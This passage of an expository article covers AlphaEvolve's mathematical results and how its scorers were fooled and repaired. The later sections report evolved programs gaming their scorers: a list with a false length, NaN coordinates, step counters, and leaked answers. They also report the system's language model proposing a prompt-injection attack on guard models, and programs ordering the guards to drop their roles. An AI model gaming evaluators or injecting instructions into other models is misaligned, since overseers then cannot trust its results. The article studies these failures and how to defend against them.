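points in every dimension d from 3 upwards. In three dimensions the coefficient is about 2.44, compared with 2 for random deletion and 2.89 for the heuristic, which Tao leaves as a conjecture. The proof is entirely human, and Will Sawin simplified part of it. Tao says that the tools did not produce the theorem directly but that their partial results and heuristics were instrumental in finding it. This seems fair, since hardly anything of AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces remains in the final construction except the idea of deleting surfaces.

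### What a hint about the known size changed

In a plane whose coordinates come from a number system with q elements, where q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew of Nikodym sets with about q² − q^1.5 points. Georgiev and colleagues first asked AlphaEvolve for small sets without mentioning these. It found sets with only about q log q fewer points than the full plane. For q = 101², q log q is about 94,000, while q^1.5 is more than a million.

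They then repeated the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that the better size was possible but giving it no construction. It immediately found sets that saved a fixed fraction of q^1.5, and eventually several that matched the known size up to the smaller terms. A stalled search of this kind is therefore weak evidence that nothing better exists. For an open problem, nobody could honestly give the same hint, because nobody knows whether a better size is possible.

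In a related experiment, they gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction as code. It succeeded after a few hundred iterations and slightly improved the construction, using tricks that happen to work well for small primes. Such tricks raise the average score but don't help with a bound meant to hold as p grows.

One of the sets in the plane is built by deleting parabolas of the form y = x² + s. Tao cleaned up this construction by choosing the values of s so that each deleted point has a line through it that avoids all the other deleted points. Each remaining point has about √q lines through it that contain just one deleted point, and putting back a small random share of the deleted points leaves at least one of these lines with none. Deep Think's analysis gave an error of order q^1.25 log q, and Tao reduced it to order q log q, which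 matches the best known result.

The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer then pointed out that the construction was a special case of a known one. As with the 48-multiplication algorithm, no one could have learned this from the score or the proof.

### A score that contradicted its authors

The de Bruin–Sharma problem concerns polynomials with complex coefficients. A critical point is a zero of the derivative. Take a polynomial of degree n, at least 4, whose zeros z₁, …, zₙ add up to 0, and call its critical points w₁, …, wₙ₋₁. The question is for which pairs of non-negative numbers (α, β) the inequality

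Σ|w|⁴ ≤ α·Σ|z|⁴ + β·(Σ|z|²)²

always holds. These pairs form the feasible region.

Tang (2025), in *Schoenberg type inequalities*, traces the problem to de Bruin and Sharma's 1999 conjecture that the pair ((n − 4)/n, 2/n²) is feasible. Cheung and Ng later proved it. For n = 5, this pair is (0.2, 0.08). When all the zeros are real, the two sides of the inequality are equal for this pair.

Two standard inequalities give two more feasible pairs. Since (Σ|z|²)² ≤ n·Σ|z|⁴, for n = 5 you can reduce the 0.08 to zero if you add 5 × 0.08 to α, which gives (0.6, 0). Since Σ|z|⁴ ≤ (Σ|z|²)², the pair (0, 0.28) is also feasible. Georgiev and colleagues believed that these three pairs were the corners of the feasible region.

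They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that rule out all the other pairs. For example, the polynomial with zeros z = 3, 3, −2, −2, −2 has critical points w = 3, −2, −2, 1. This gives Σw⁴ = 114, Σz⁴ = 210 and (Σz²)² = 900, which rules out every pair with 210α + 900β < 114. The scorer measured the area of the pairs that no polynomial had ruled out, and smaller areas scored better.

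The area didn't shrink as far as they expected. For odd n, the search couldn't rule out some pairs that they thought were infeasible. With n = 5 and β = 0, it ruled out values of α only up to 114/210, or about 0.543, instead of 0.6. With α = 0, it ruled out values of β only up to 0.21 instead of 0.28. A similar gap appeared for even n.

Showing that 0.6 can't be lowered requires five real zeros for which (Σz²)² equals 5·Σz⁴, which happens only if all five have the same absolute value. The zeros must also sum to 0, and five numbers with the same absolute value can't do that unless they are all 0. AlphaEvolve's polynomial gets as close to equality as this condition allows, with two zeros on one side of 0 and three on the other. For even n, half the zeros can be 1 and half −1, so the expected value is correct.

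The other corner has the same fault. Showing that 0.28 can't be lowered would require a polynomial with only one zero different from 0, but then the zeros wouldn't sum to 0. The best polynomial found has zeros 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4. The authors had overlooked this consequence of the condition on the sum.

### Surprise or exploit?

A result that contradicts the experts could also come from a faulty scorer, but in this case several things pointed the other way.

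The score was worse than expected, and the feasible region looked too large. Ruling out more pairs improved the score, so an exploit would have ruled out too many and made the region look too small. Numerical errors in the critical points could have had this effect.

A weak search would also leave the region too large, so this alone didn't show that the authors were wrong. But for even n, the same set-up reached the expected value of α when β = 0, and a weak search would have no obvious reason to fail there only for odd n. The polynomials also followed a simple pattern, which gave exact fractions that anyone can check by hand, as in the example with 114 and 210.

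The strongest reason was that Georgiev and colleagues could find the specific mistake in their own reasoning. The search had failed to do something impossible, and they noticed the mistake when they looked at why, although they describe AlphaEvolve as having noticed it.

Even so, a list of polynomials can only rule pairs out and can't prove that the surviving ones are feasible, so the team published two conjectures. For odd n, they proposed that the inequality holds with β = 0 and

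α = (n³ − 2n² + 3n − 14) / (n(n² + 3)),

and for every n from 4 upwards, that it holds with α = 0 and

β = ((n − 2)⁴ + n − 2) / (n²(n − 1)²).

For n = 5, these are the values 0.543 and 0.21 from the search.

Both are now theorems. Georgiev and colleagues credit Quanyu Tang with the proofs, but Zhang's *Kushel-Tyaglov's problem, sharp Schoenberg-type inequalities and majorization relations* (2026) credits Tang and Zhang jointly. The work grew out of a method in Tang's *An interpolation approach to Schoenberg type inequalities* (2025). Tang uses the zeros of the polynomial to build a matrix whose eigenvalues are the critical points and one extra 0. He bounds the size of this matrix in two easy cases, one based on squares and one that depends only on the largest zero. A general theorem then gives a bound for every power in between. For fourth powers, the bound shows that α = (n − 2)/n works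 with β = 0. This is the old value, 0.6 for n = 5. Tang's example of equality requires n to be even, so the odd case needed a further argument.

Zhang has since found the best constant with β = 0 for every degree and every positive power, not just the fourth. He had reduced the general odd-degree case to polynomials with real zeros but couldn't complete the proof until ChatGPT suggested an approach. By his theorem, for odd degrees from 5 upwards and every power above 2, equality holds only in the trivial case where every zero is 0 and for multiples of AlphaEvolve's pattern, rotated or not. In that pattern, the zeros are split as evenly as possible between two real values.

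## Ramsey graphs and hardness results: when checking is itself expensive

Checking a 512-point cap set takes about a second, because the check only has to go through the pairs of points. For some other finite constructions, the obvious check takes hours, or longer than the age of the universe. A search has to check every candidate, so it needs a faster method, and a faster method is more likely to contain a mistake.

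The Ramsey number R(r,s) is the smallest n for which every graph on n vertices contains either r vertices that are all connected to each other or s vertices with no connections among them. The pentagon has no triangle and no three mutually unconnected vertices, so R(3,3) is at least 6.

The Ramsey number R(3, 3) is 6. In a graph on six vertices, any vertex is either connected to at least three others or unconnected to at least three. If it is connected to three, either two of those are connected to each other, which makes a triangle with the first vertex, or none of the three are connected to each other. The same argument works with "connected" and "unconnected" swapped.

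The exact value of R(3,13) is unknown. To prove that it is at least 61, you need a graph on 60 vertices with no triangle and no 13 mutually unconnected vertices. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) report in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures: Ramsey Numbers* that AlphaEvolve found one, which raised the lower bound from 60 to 61.

### Five trillion sets of thirteen

Sixty vertices form only 34,220 sets of three, so looking for triangles is easy, but they form about 5.2 × 10^12 sets of 13. At a billion sets per second, checking them all would take 86 minutes, which is fine for one final check but far too slow for a search. The 236-vertex graph behind another of AlphaEvolve's bounds, R(4,20) ≥ 237, has about 5 × 10^28 sets of 20. Checking all of those at the same speed would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

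A better method builds the set one vertex at a time. After choosing a vertex, the program crosses out every vertex joined to it by an edge and picks the next from what is left. If it has chosen five vertices and only seven remain, it can't reach 13, so it skips every set that starts with those five.

Symmetry also reduces the checking. Several of the evolved programs search only circulant graphs. In a circulant graph, such as the pentagon, the vertices sit in a circle and the distance between two of them determines whether they are connected. Every vertex has the same surroundings, so the program only has to look for forbidden sets that include one chosen vertex.

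An unreliable check can still save time. If a quick search finds 13 mutually unconnected vertices, the program can discard the graph immediately. The program needs an exact method only when the search finds none, since the graph may still be invalid. One of the evolved programs for triangle-free graphs works this way.

### The new Ramsey bounds

The five bounds announced in March 2026 each improve the record by one. The upper bounds in the table come from *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski, 1994), a survey last revised in April 2026.

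| Ramsey number | Previous lower bound | AlphaEvolve | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 60 | 61 | 68 |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 100 | 120 |
| R(4,13) | 138 | 139 | 256 |
| R(4,14) | 147 | 148 | 307 |
| R(4,15) | 158 | 159 | 364 |

Nagda and colleagues have since raised four more lower bounds: R(4,16) from 170 to 174, R(4,18) from 205 to 209, R(4,19) from 213 to 219 and R(4,20) from 234 to 237. AlphaEvolve also matched the best known bounds in many other cases, including some for which earlier researchers hadn't described their methods.

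The paper calls AlphaEvolve a single "meta-algorithm" for all of these results, but it evolved a different search program for each Ramsey number. The program for R(4,13) starts from a graph on 127 vertices that connects two vertices when their difference is a cube modulo 127. It then adds vertices one at a time. Each new vertex copies the connections of an existing one, with about 5–15% of them flipped, and the program then flips more edges to remove the violations.

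*New Lower Bounds for 28 Classical Ramsey Numbers* (Exoo and Tatarevic, 2015) had started from the same 127-vertex graph to reach the previous record of 138, and the evolved program gets one vertex further. The graph may well have been in the language model's training data.

Some steps in these programs do less than their names suggest. "Automorphism teleportation", in the program for R(4,16), multiplies every distance around the circle by the same number. Doing this to a pentagon gives a five-pointed star, which is the same graph drawn differently. The step therefore can't remove any violations by itself, and it can help only if another part of the program depends on how the vertices are numbered.

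Like the kissing-number scorer, the evolved programs measure how badly a candidate breaks the rules. The program for R(4,20) minimises 1,000 times the number of forbidden sets of four, plus the size of the largest unconnected set, so it gives priority to reducing the sets of four. AlphaEvolve's scorer also adds a bonus for a "prospect", a graph with few violations, so the search can favour a program that has almost reached a new size.

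Nagda and colleagues published the graphs and code, so readers can check the results. Radziszowski's survey credits them with the five March bounds, which shows that a specialist accepts the results but is weaker evidence than an independent check of the graphs. For example, the survey's 1995 version cited a proof that R(3,13) ≥ 60, which turned out to be wrong.

At least one of the four later bounds is already well below the best claimed bound. *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (August 2026) puts the bound 15 higher than AlphaEvolve's 237. A graph with no 20 mutually unconnected vertices can't have 21 either, so 252 would also beat the survey's bound of 242 for R(4,21). The survey's next bound jumps to 314, for R(4,22), which suggests that the bounds just before it were weak.

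### What a gadget does

The same three authors had faced an expensive check in an earlier paper. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures: Hardness of Approximation* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to prove limits on what efficient algorithms can do.

One of their problems is MAX-k-CUT, in which you give each vertex of a graph one of k colours so that as many edges as possible join vertices of different colours. The problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. An approximation algorithm guarantees a certain share of the best possible result, and a hardness theorem shows that guaranteeing more than a certain share is also NP-hard.

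Proofs of this kind often use gadgets. A gadget is a small piece of one problem that imitates a single condition from another. Suppose you want to express "at least one of x1, x2 and x3 is true" using only conditions that involve at most two variables. You can add an extra variable, z, and use these ten conditions:

- x1, x2, x3 and z are each true (four conditions).
- No two of x1, x2 and x3 are both true (three conditions, one for each pair).
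- x1 is true or z is false, and likewise for x2 and x3 (three conditions).

If at least one of x1, x2 and x3 is true, the right choice of z satisfies seven of the ten. If all three are false, the most you can satisfy is six. So breaking the original condition always costs at least one of the ten. (The paper prints the last group with x1, x2 and x3 false instead of true. This must be a misprint, because making all three false and z true would then satisfy seven conditions.)

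For MAX-3-CUT, the original conditions are equations modulo 3, such as x + y + z = 1. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from one in which only slightly more than a third can. The gadget turns each equation into a small graph, and these combine into one large graph. A colouring cuts an edge if the edge's two ends have different colours. In the first case, some colouring cuts about 57/62 of the edges, while in the second, no colouring cuts more than about 55/62.

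Suppose an efficient algorithm always achieved clearly more than 55/57 of the best possible cut. On a graph from the first case, it would cut more than 55/62 of the edges, which is impossible for a graph from the second. The algorithm would therefore distinguish the two cases, so guaranteeing more than 55/57 (about 0.965) of the best cut is NP-hard.

### Three hardness results

The table lists the hardness results proved using the new gadgets. Smaller numbers are stronger results for the two cut problems, while larger numbers are stronger for the travelling salesman problem.

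| Problem | Previous hardness result | AlphaEvolve's gadget | Best known guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-4-CUT | 0.9883 | 0.987 | 0.857 |
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.836 |
| Metric travelling salesman | 117/116 | 111/110 | just under 1.5 |

The MAX-3-CUT result beats earlier results that used gadgets with standard starting problems, but it is not a record, because Austrin, O'Donnell, Tan and Wright had already proved a stronger one with a custom-built argument. The MAX-4-CUT result improves the record by a little over 0.001. For both problems, most of the gap between what algorithms can guarantee and what is known to be impossible remains.

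The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the metric version, going directly from one city to another is never longer than taking a detour. Under the new theorem, it is NP-hard to find a trip guaranteed to be within about 0.91% of the shortest, up from 0.86% in the earlier result.

In the new travelling salesman gadget, the shortest way to connect the vertices has length 10 if the equation holds and at least 11 if it doesn't. In the previous gadget, these lengths were 13 and 14. Breaking an equation still adds one, but that is now a larger share of the total. The rest of the construction also adds length, so the final factor is 111/110 rather than 11/10.

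This problem needed the most human work. Earlier authors had analysed the gadget and the surrounding construction together, so a scorer had no separate object to test. Nagda and colleagues rewrote the proof so that it depends on the gadget only through quantities that code can compute. One resulting gadget has only 12 vertices, but checking it involves roughly 11!, or 40 million, constraints. The team had to write the checking code carefully for it to run in about a second.

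### Asking for a witness

Nagda and colleagues found a way to avoid a slow calculation in a question about random graphs. They wanted a graph with a large cut, meaning a division of the vertices into two groups with many edges between them. The graph also had to be Ramanujan, meaning that certain numbers computed from its connections satisfy a condition that makes it resemble a random graph. Testing that condition is fast, but finding the largest cut takes exponential time.

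Each candidate program therefore outputs both a graph and a cut. The scorer rejects the graph if it isn't Ramanujan, and otherwise returns the share of edges that cross the cut. A larger cut may exist, but the given one proves a lower bound on the maximum.

The best graph found with four edges at each vertex has 124 vertices, and its cut contains 226 of the 248 edges, or 91.1%, up from the previous 87.5%. If a conjecture by Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu is true, then for typical large random graphs of this type, no efficient method can certify that every cut contains less than 91.1% of the edges. The team also proved, without AlphaEvolve, that an efficient method can certify a limit of 91.6%, which leaves a gap of about half a percentage point.

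Large graphs of this kind are hard to find but easy to verify using the cut that comes with them, although Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes both tasks as very hard. The cut is enough because the claim is that a large cut exists. A single example can't confirm a Ramsey bound, which requires that certain sets don't exist, or a gadget proof, which requires that no colouring does better than the stated limit.

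The search can fail even when verification is fast. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody knows whether one of size 668 exists. A computer can quickly check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but AlphaEvolve didn't find a matrix of this size. It also failed to reproduce a matrix of size 428, even though the construction has been public since 2005.

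### Evolving the checking code

To score a gadget for MAX-k-CUT, a program has to find the best colouring of a small graph, which is itself a MAX-k-CUT problem. With k colours and m vertices, there are k^m colourings. The largest gadget for three colours has 14 vertices and about 4.8 million colourings, and the largest for four colours has 19 vertices and about 275 billion. With a brute-force checker, AlphaEvolve already slowed down badly at 11 vertices and three colours.

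Larger gadgets tended to give better results for MAX-3-CUT, so the checker's speed limited the theorem's strength. The team therefore used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the checker. They generated test graphs from 20 random models and scored each new version by the largest number of vertices it could handle in an average of one second.

The final checkers were about 10,000 times faster than brute force on the largest gadgets. For three colours, most of the gain came from moving the main calculation from Python to an optimised numerical library. For four colours, the evolved checker used branch and bound, a method that abandons a partial colouring once it can't lead to a better result than the best so far. It still took about a second per gadget, so a program that searches for 1,000 seconds can score about 1,000 gadgets. Brute force would need nearly three hours to score one.

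This means the search also optimises the scorer. A checker can run faster by skipping colourings, so a search that rewards speed will favour incorrect checkers unless something else rules them out. Nagda and colleagues say this was their biggest challenge.

Such a mistake can also improve a gadget's score, as the gadget with ten conditions shows. A checker that tries only z = true does half the work, but it would report that you can always satisfy at least six conditions when the original condition holds, and at most four when it doesn't. The correct numbers are seven and six, so the faulty checker makes the gadget look much better than it is. A search that relied on this checker would favour the gadgets whose scores it inflated most.

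The team used two tests to exclude incorrect checkers. They compared each checker's answers with known answers on the test graphs, and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either test alone let incorrect checkers through, but when the team read the code themselves, they found that the two tests together were enough.

The comparison was also less reliable for the largest test graphs. Brute force was too slow to check them, so the team used answers from earlier evolved checkers that had passed both tests. If one of those checkers had an error that appeared only on large graphs, later versions would have been compared against its wrong answers, so a checker with the same error could pass and a correct one could fail.

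### The final check with slow code

The theorems do not depend on the fast code being correct, because the team rechecked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that goes through every colouring. The fast code only has to guide the search, as with the fast and slow scorers for functions. If it had overrated a gadget, the brute-force check would have exposed the error. If it had wrongly rejected a good one, the team might have missed a stronger theorem, but the published ones would still be true.

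A three-hour check is too slow to run on every candidate, but it is practical for a finished gadget. The paper lists the edges of the gadgets, so other researchers can repeat the check with their own code. They would still need to read the human proof that connects a gadget to a hardness theorem, since the brute-force program tests only the gadget.

The final check also depends on the brute-force program being correct. If it had a bug, the evolved checkers might have had the same one, because they started from brute-force code and had to reproduce its answers. The best protection is that such a program can be short and simple. Pasin Manurangsi, a computer scientist who helped the team, also reproduced some of the early gadgets by hand, including one that the team could prove optimal.

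Independently written code gives stronger protection, because two programmers are less likely to make the same mistake. In October 2026, Cremer raised the lower bound for R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and for R(8,10) from 343 to 345, using search code that an AI coding agent wrote under his guidance (*Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, 2026). He then checked the graph behind each new bound with two exhaustive programs written independently of each other.

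## Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments: how scorers were fooled and repaired

The people who found the new gadgets and Ramsey graphs could write and test their own checking code, but many mathematicians who might want to use AlphaEvolve rarely write code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a study in which Google DeepMind gave 11 outside mathematicians access to the system for three months to work on problems of their own choosing. They were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe, and their programming experience ranged from almost none to fluent Python. Together they ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each.

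The researchers held a 45-minute introductory session with each participant and interviewed them again after three or four weeks. They also kept the messages from a channel the participants shared with the developers, and logged each experiment's scorer, running time and results.

Google DeepMind built the system and the interface and ran the study. The study describes exploits as a frequent failure pattern but doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments had one or how many of the 11 people ran into them. It is therefore good evidence of what exploits look like and how people respond to them, but not of how common they are.

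### A list with a false length

One participant said the search "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." A Python program can define its own version of a list and set the length that other code gets when it checks.

The study doesn't print the code, but a cap set scorer shows how this could work. Suppose the scorer goes through the vectors that a candidate program returns, checks every pair, and uses the length of the list as the score if it finds no line. The candidate returns four valid vectors in a modified list whose length always comes out as 10,000. The scorer finds no line among the four vectors and awards 10,000 points, although dimension 8 has only 6,561 vectors.

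The mathematical test in this scorer is correct, and AlphaEvolve can't edit the scorer. But when the scorer looks up the length, Python runs code that the candidate program supplied.

Google's own experts, who used the system before the outside mathematicians did, saw programs get high scores by returning a value of an unexpected type. An unexpected value can have the same effect. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as infinity minus infinity, and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. The kissing-number loss adds max(0, 2 − d) for every pair of spheres at distance d. If the coordinates are NaN then so is d, and Python evaluates max(0, NaN) as 0. A million spheres with NaN coordinates would therefore have no overlap at all, in any dimension. (Python evaluates max(NaN, 0) as NaN, so whether the loophole exists depends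 on the order in which someone typed the two terms.)

An optimiser that only adjusts numbers can exploit errors in a formula, such as a gap between sample points or a loose tolerance. It may also produce NaN by chance. But it can't change what "length" means, because it only supplies numbers. A program can define new types, read the clock, remember earlier calls, or do anything else that the language and the surrounding system allow. The language model was also trained on a lot of code that does these things, so it is much more likely to produce them than random changes are.

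The usual remedy is to accept only data from the candidate program. The program runs separately and writes its construction as plain text. The scorer then reads the text as ordinary integers and counts them itself. FunSearch's cap set skeleton had a similar advantage, because the evolved function only ranked vectors, while the skeleton's fixed code built the set.

### Gains from luck

The internal experts also saw scores rise by chance alone. In search mode, a program that uses random numbers may beat its parent only because of a lucky start. If the scorer is sound, the construction it found is still valid and the record stands. But the new program may be no better than the old one, and the search may build on it for days.

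One participant couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Participants looked at the score chart to see whether the gains were small enough to be chance or rounding error, and sometimes let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would emerge. Running the old and new programs several times each with fresh random numbers would test for luck more directly.

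### Test runs and a critique agent

A full experiment can take thousands of calls to a language model over several days, so the interface has a test stage that uses little compute. The user describes the problem, and a language model drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the scorer. The user then runs the draft once and looks at the scores and a picture of the construction.

A language model may therefore write the scorer as well as the candidates, and a mathematician who doesn't read code can't check it line by line. In internal tests, the drafts weren't always right the first time. One participant complained that asking for a change to one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code." If the lost part contained a check, the scorer could start accepting invalid constructions without producing an error message. A simple precaution is to keep a few constructions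 that the scorer ought to reject, such as K(2,3) for the graph problem, and run the scorer on them after every edit.

The interface also includes a critique agent, a language model that checks the set-up and flags likely loopholes. Its prompt lists common exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. The agent runs before the search begins, so candidate programs can't evolve to get past it.

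*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* says that the critique agent was effective against common exploits, but that others still often emerged during the runs. It also says there is limited evidence for many of the interface's tools, which were simple first attempts. It reports no comparison between experiments with and without the agent, so we don't know how many exploits the agent prevented. The agent is probably least useful against a loophole that depends on the details of a new problem, since nobody will have added it to the list.

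### Pictures, second scores and restarts

During a run, participants rarely read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They mostly looked at the constructions and pictures of them.

Tao's blog post, *math discovery at scale*, describes a search for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. The first scorer accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points so close together that their distances passed as equal. A drawing would probably have exposed this, because most of the vertices would seem to be missing.

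Participants also added second scores as a cross-check. One participant wanted "the best score that has no violations", which requires the scorer to report the number of violations separately. If it reports only a combined total, a high score may come from a valid construction or from one with a few violations but more points.

When the mathematicians found a loophole, they changed the set-up and started again. The study charts one participant's runs on one matrix problem, which were short at first and only later lasted several days. Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

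Stopping and restarting is a reasonable way to find loopholes if computing time is free, and the participants had no strict limits on it. Someone who pays for every run has more reason to test the scorer by hand first.

### Partial credit for hyperplanes

Some scorers mislead the search without any exploit, because they give too little information or reward the wrong kind of progress. One participant wanted to cut a set of edges with as few hyperplanes as possible. (A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on.) The study doesn't name the problem, but the messages fit a known puzzle about cutting every edge of an n-dimensional cube. It's easy to do this with n hyperplanes, by putting one across the middle in each direction, but hard to do it with fewer.

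If the score is just the number of hyperplanes, almost every change either leaves it the same or ruins the solution. A member of the AlphaEvolve team pointed out that the search reached n easily, or n − 1 with a hint, but that the score then gave no measure of progress toward the next improvement.

The participant asked about partial scores, so that 5.1 would mean a solution needed six hyperplanes but nearly managed with five. The team member suggested favouring five hyperplanes that cover almost everything. The participant replied that the share of edges cut was a natural measure, but in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team member proposed a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search try incomplete solutions while still preferring complete ones.

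An ordinary cube shows why the penalty for missed edges has to be high. Three planes can cut all 12 of its edges, but two planes can cut at most 10. If the search minimises the number of planes plus the fraction of edges missed, two planes that miss two edges score 2 + 2/12, or about 2.17, which beats the correct answer's score of 3. The search then appears to be approaching a two-plane solution that doesn't exist.

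With a penalty of 1 for each missed edge, the same two planes score 4 and rank below the three planes. Two planes that miss four edges score 6, so the search can still rank incomplete attempts. But the penalty doesn't resolve the participant's objection, because an arrangement that cuts 99% of the edges may not help find one that cuts them all.

Georgiev and colleagues used a similar penalty for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The scorer rejected arrangements with overlaps. For the rest, it counted the tiles and added a penalty of 1 for each uncovered square too many or too few in a row or column. Removing a tile from a valid arrangement lowers the total by 1, but each square this uncovers adds 2, once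 for its row and once for its column, so a program can't improve its score by leaving out a tile.

The prompt asked for a construction that works for every n, but the team knew that this scorer tested only perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all of those. When the team ran one of the evolved programs on other sizes, its arrangements were optimal for only some of them.

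### Tao's advice on scorers

In *math discovery at scale*, Tao says it takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort" to design a scorer that AlphaEvolve can't exploit. He suggests using exact or interval arithmetic instead of ordinary floating-point numbers, and assuming the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain.

His main example is the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. The candidate program outputs only a path, as a sequence of shifts and rotations. The scorer starts with a shape that fills the corridor and removes every part that would leave the corridor along that path. The program therefore can't submit a shape that doesn't fit.

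A path is a list of separate positions, though, and a sofa might pass through the wall while moving from one to the next. If a path had only one position before the corner and one after it, a scorer that checked only those positions would accept a sofa far too big to make the turn. The team's scorer counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout.

Georgiev and colleagues also tried a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. They smoothed the path into very small steps, divided the sofa into cells, and counted a cell only if all of it was certain to stay inside the corridor. This proved that AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81. Because the method is cautious, this figure is about 0.03 below their best estimate of 1.84, but it is still well above their estimates of 1.7391 and 1.7699 for two earlier designs.

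They also tested the approach on the original flat problem, where mathematicians recently proved which sofa has the largest area. AlphaEvolve found a sofa within 0.02% of that area.

### When the scorer includes a language model

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the scorer depends on answers from a language model. At the end of their paper, Georgiev and colleagues describe two experiments in which the scorer ran evolved programs that could send questions to language models.

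In one game, the program had to identify a hidden function. It earned 1,000 points for a correct guess, but lost 1 point for each look at the function's value at a chosen input and 10 points for each simple question to a language model that had access to the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. At first, the programs' questions were sensible, such as whether the function was periodic.

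Testing each program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of model calls, so the team could afford only a very cheap model. They told it never to reveal the function, but it sometimes began its answer by stating it, and the top-scoring programs became those that got it to do this fastest.

The team then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the model and treated any other answer as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model still got many answers wrong, especially for complicated functions. The evolved programs did better than programs without access to language models but were less reliable than the team had hoped.

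The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only if the question is about the prize behind door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards. The scorer tested the program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes and averaged its winnings.

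Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that always wins $110 if the guards follow their rules. It scored only $83 because the cheap models couldn't reliably answer questions of the form "If I asked you whether this is true, would you say yes?" Clearer wording raised the score to $94.

AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed in writing to attack the simulation instead of following the puzzle's rules. It suggested prompt injection, which means sending a model text designed to override its instructions. Later programs told the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully, and one of these programs reached the full $110.

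The scorer therefore gave a correct solution $83 and a wrong one $110. The winning program would fail in the real puzzle, where a guard who always lies would ignore the instruction and lie. Fixed code could have played the guards if the programs had asked their questions in a formal notation, but that would have defeated the purpose of an experiment about calling language models.

A search can reward K(2,3) without anything in the system recognising it as a loophole. In the guard puzzle, however, the language model's written reasoning identified the weakness and described how to exploit it. This shows that reasoning can guide the search for loopholes, though not that the model wanted to cheat in any human sense. The same risk arises whenever a language model grades candidates inside the loop, as AlphaEvolve allows for properties such as simplicity.

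### A ranking function that could count steps

One paper that came out of the user study, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), gives a detailed account of building a scorer. It deals with resolution of singularities, which means removing the points where a curve or surface crosses itself or has a sharp tip.

For example, the curve y² = x² + x³ crosses itself at the origin. Let t be the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the curve, so that y = xt. The equation becomes x²(t² − 1 − x) = 0. Apart from the factor x², this is the smooth curve x = t² − 1, which passes through x = 0 twice, at t = 1 and t = −1, so the two branches that crossed are now separate.

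This operation is called a blow-up. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that repeated blow-ups can remove every singularity if the equations use ordinary numbers. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime, the problem is still open in dimensions 4 and higher.

One way to prove that the blow-ups eventually end is to find a ranking function, which gives each singularity a rank that falls with every blow-up and can't fall forever. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for one in a simplified simulation, mainly with arithmetic modulo 3. Each candidate function takes 26 numbers that describe a singularity and returns a rank. The scorer simulates up to 30 blow-ups on each test singularity and counts how often the ranks break the rules.

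Some early candidates exploited the scorer by using signals that depended on how long the simulation had been running. A function that returns 30 minus the number of blow-ups so far would decrease at every step and get a perfect score, but a mathematician would learn nothing about singularities from it. Bérczi restricted the inputs and made the scorer call each function twice on the same numbers and reject it if the answers differed. This check catches functions that use a clock, random numbers or a hidden counter. The scorer also heavily penalized NaN, infinite values and results of the wrong type.

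Calling a function twice can't detect a step counter that is already among its inputs. One of the 26 numbers measures the total multiplicity, at the current point, of the exceptional divisors, which are the pieces that blow-ups add. In the simulation, this total grows as long as the blow-ups keep using the same coordinate, so it can serve as a step counter for a while. Bérczi's final ranking functions subtract this total in a component that matters only when the first three tie.

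Bérczi had a good reason to include this number, because real resolution algorithms also use exceptional divisors to record earlier blow-ups. A geometer would have to judge whether it measures the singularity or just the time, since testing the code can't settle that.

The rule for a falling rank also had to change. It first required the rank to fall at every step, which was too strict because natural measures of complexity can stay level or rise for a while in this kind of arithmetic. The final version required a new lowest rank at least once every five steps. Bérczi ran about eleven experiments, each lasting from three hours to two days, and revised the setup between them. He says the most time-consuming part of the project was getting choices like these to match the mathematical goal.

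The test singularities needed as much attention as the rules. On a broad first collection, the best function handled only 14 cases. Bérczi then narrowed the problem to 71 cases in dimension 4, and AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations. The function's ranks weren't whole numbers, so in principle they could keep falling forever (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). Bérczi had AlphaEvolve find a whole-number version, which also got a perfect score.

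OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then found a singularity outside the test set on which the whole-number version failed. Bérczi added it and other difficult cases, bringing the total to 100, and after about four hours AlphaEvolve found a function that handled them all. He presents the results as conjectures. The perfect score on 100 cases is only modest evidence for them, since a function with a perfect score on 71 had already failed on a new case.

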